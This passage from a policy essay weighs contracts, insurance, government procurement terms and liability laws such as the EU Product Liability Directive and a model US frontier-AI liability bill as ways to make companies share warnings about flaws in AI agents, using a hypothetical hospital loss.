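A **contract** is the simplest route. The hospital could require B to report any serious flaw in its agent within five days, and to pass on any relevant warning it receives from others. Hospitals are used to such terms because US health-privacy rules already require vendors that handle patient data to report data breaches to them. If B withheld a warning, the hospital could sue for breach of contract without proving that B owed it a duty of care under negligence law, and could seek compensation for its financial losses up to any cap in the contract. The hospital has no contract with A, but a model developer could put similar terms into its agreements with both A and B. Each would report flaws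 to the developer, which would pass them on.

**Insurance** could also help warnings reach other companies. Cyber policies commonly require the policyholder to notify the insurer promptly of an incident. An insurer that covers both A and B would have to pay for B's accident as well as A's, so it has a good reason to pass on what A tells it, with A's name removed. It could also charge less to companies that share information. But an ordinary policy may not require A to report a flaw it found in testing if A has had no incident and expects no claim.

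**Government contracts** already require defence contractors that handle certain sensitive information to report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours. The White House's 2024 purchasing memorandum extended the idea to serious AI incidents, but the Trump administration replaced that memorandum in April 2025, so current contracts need not contain the same terms. CISA 2015 does not let an agency make sharing cyber threat indicators a condition of a contract, so the agency would need authority from another law to require it. Even then, the reports would go to the government, which would still have to pass them on to companies like B.

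**New liability statutes** could go further. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect that appears later if it still controls the software. Only individuals can claim compensation, so a patient injured by B's agent could claim under the directive, but the hospital could not use it to recover its $40 million.

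In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, published a model bill for US states, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. The bill would classify frontier AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A model could be defective if its developer, or anyone else in its "value chain", knew or should have known of a risk and did not adequately warn the companies and people downstream. The value chain covers those who design, distribute or deploy the model in ways that contribute to the harm. Those responsible could be jointly liable, so the hospital could collect its full damages from any one of them and leave them to divide the cost among themselves.

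According to the findings in the Future of Life Institute's bill, developers routinely use contracts to shift liability onto businesses that have little ability to test the model. The bill would prevent developers from enforcing terms that require those businesses to cover the developer's liability under the Act. Developers would also have to keep test results and incident reports for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. These two rules would help the hospital prove what a developer knew in March.

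None of this would make A liable for staying silent in the original case. A's model did not contribute to the shutdown, so A is outside the value chain. If A and B both used C's model, the bill could make C liable for failing to warn B, but A would still have no clear duty, because warnings go downstream from developers to users. Although A finds the flaw first in this case, the bill does not require it to tell C.

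A legislature could close that gap by requiring companies that build on a model to report serious flaws to its developer, and the developer to warn its other customers. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will impose the first of these requirements for vulnerabilities in components. A US version would need some protection for the company that reports. Ramakrishnan worries that liability discourages developers from investigating risks, and a duty that began only when A discovered a flaw would give A a reason not to look for one.
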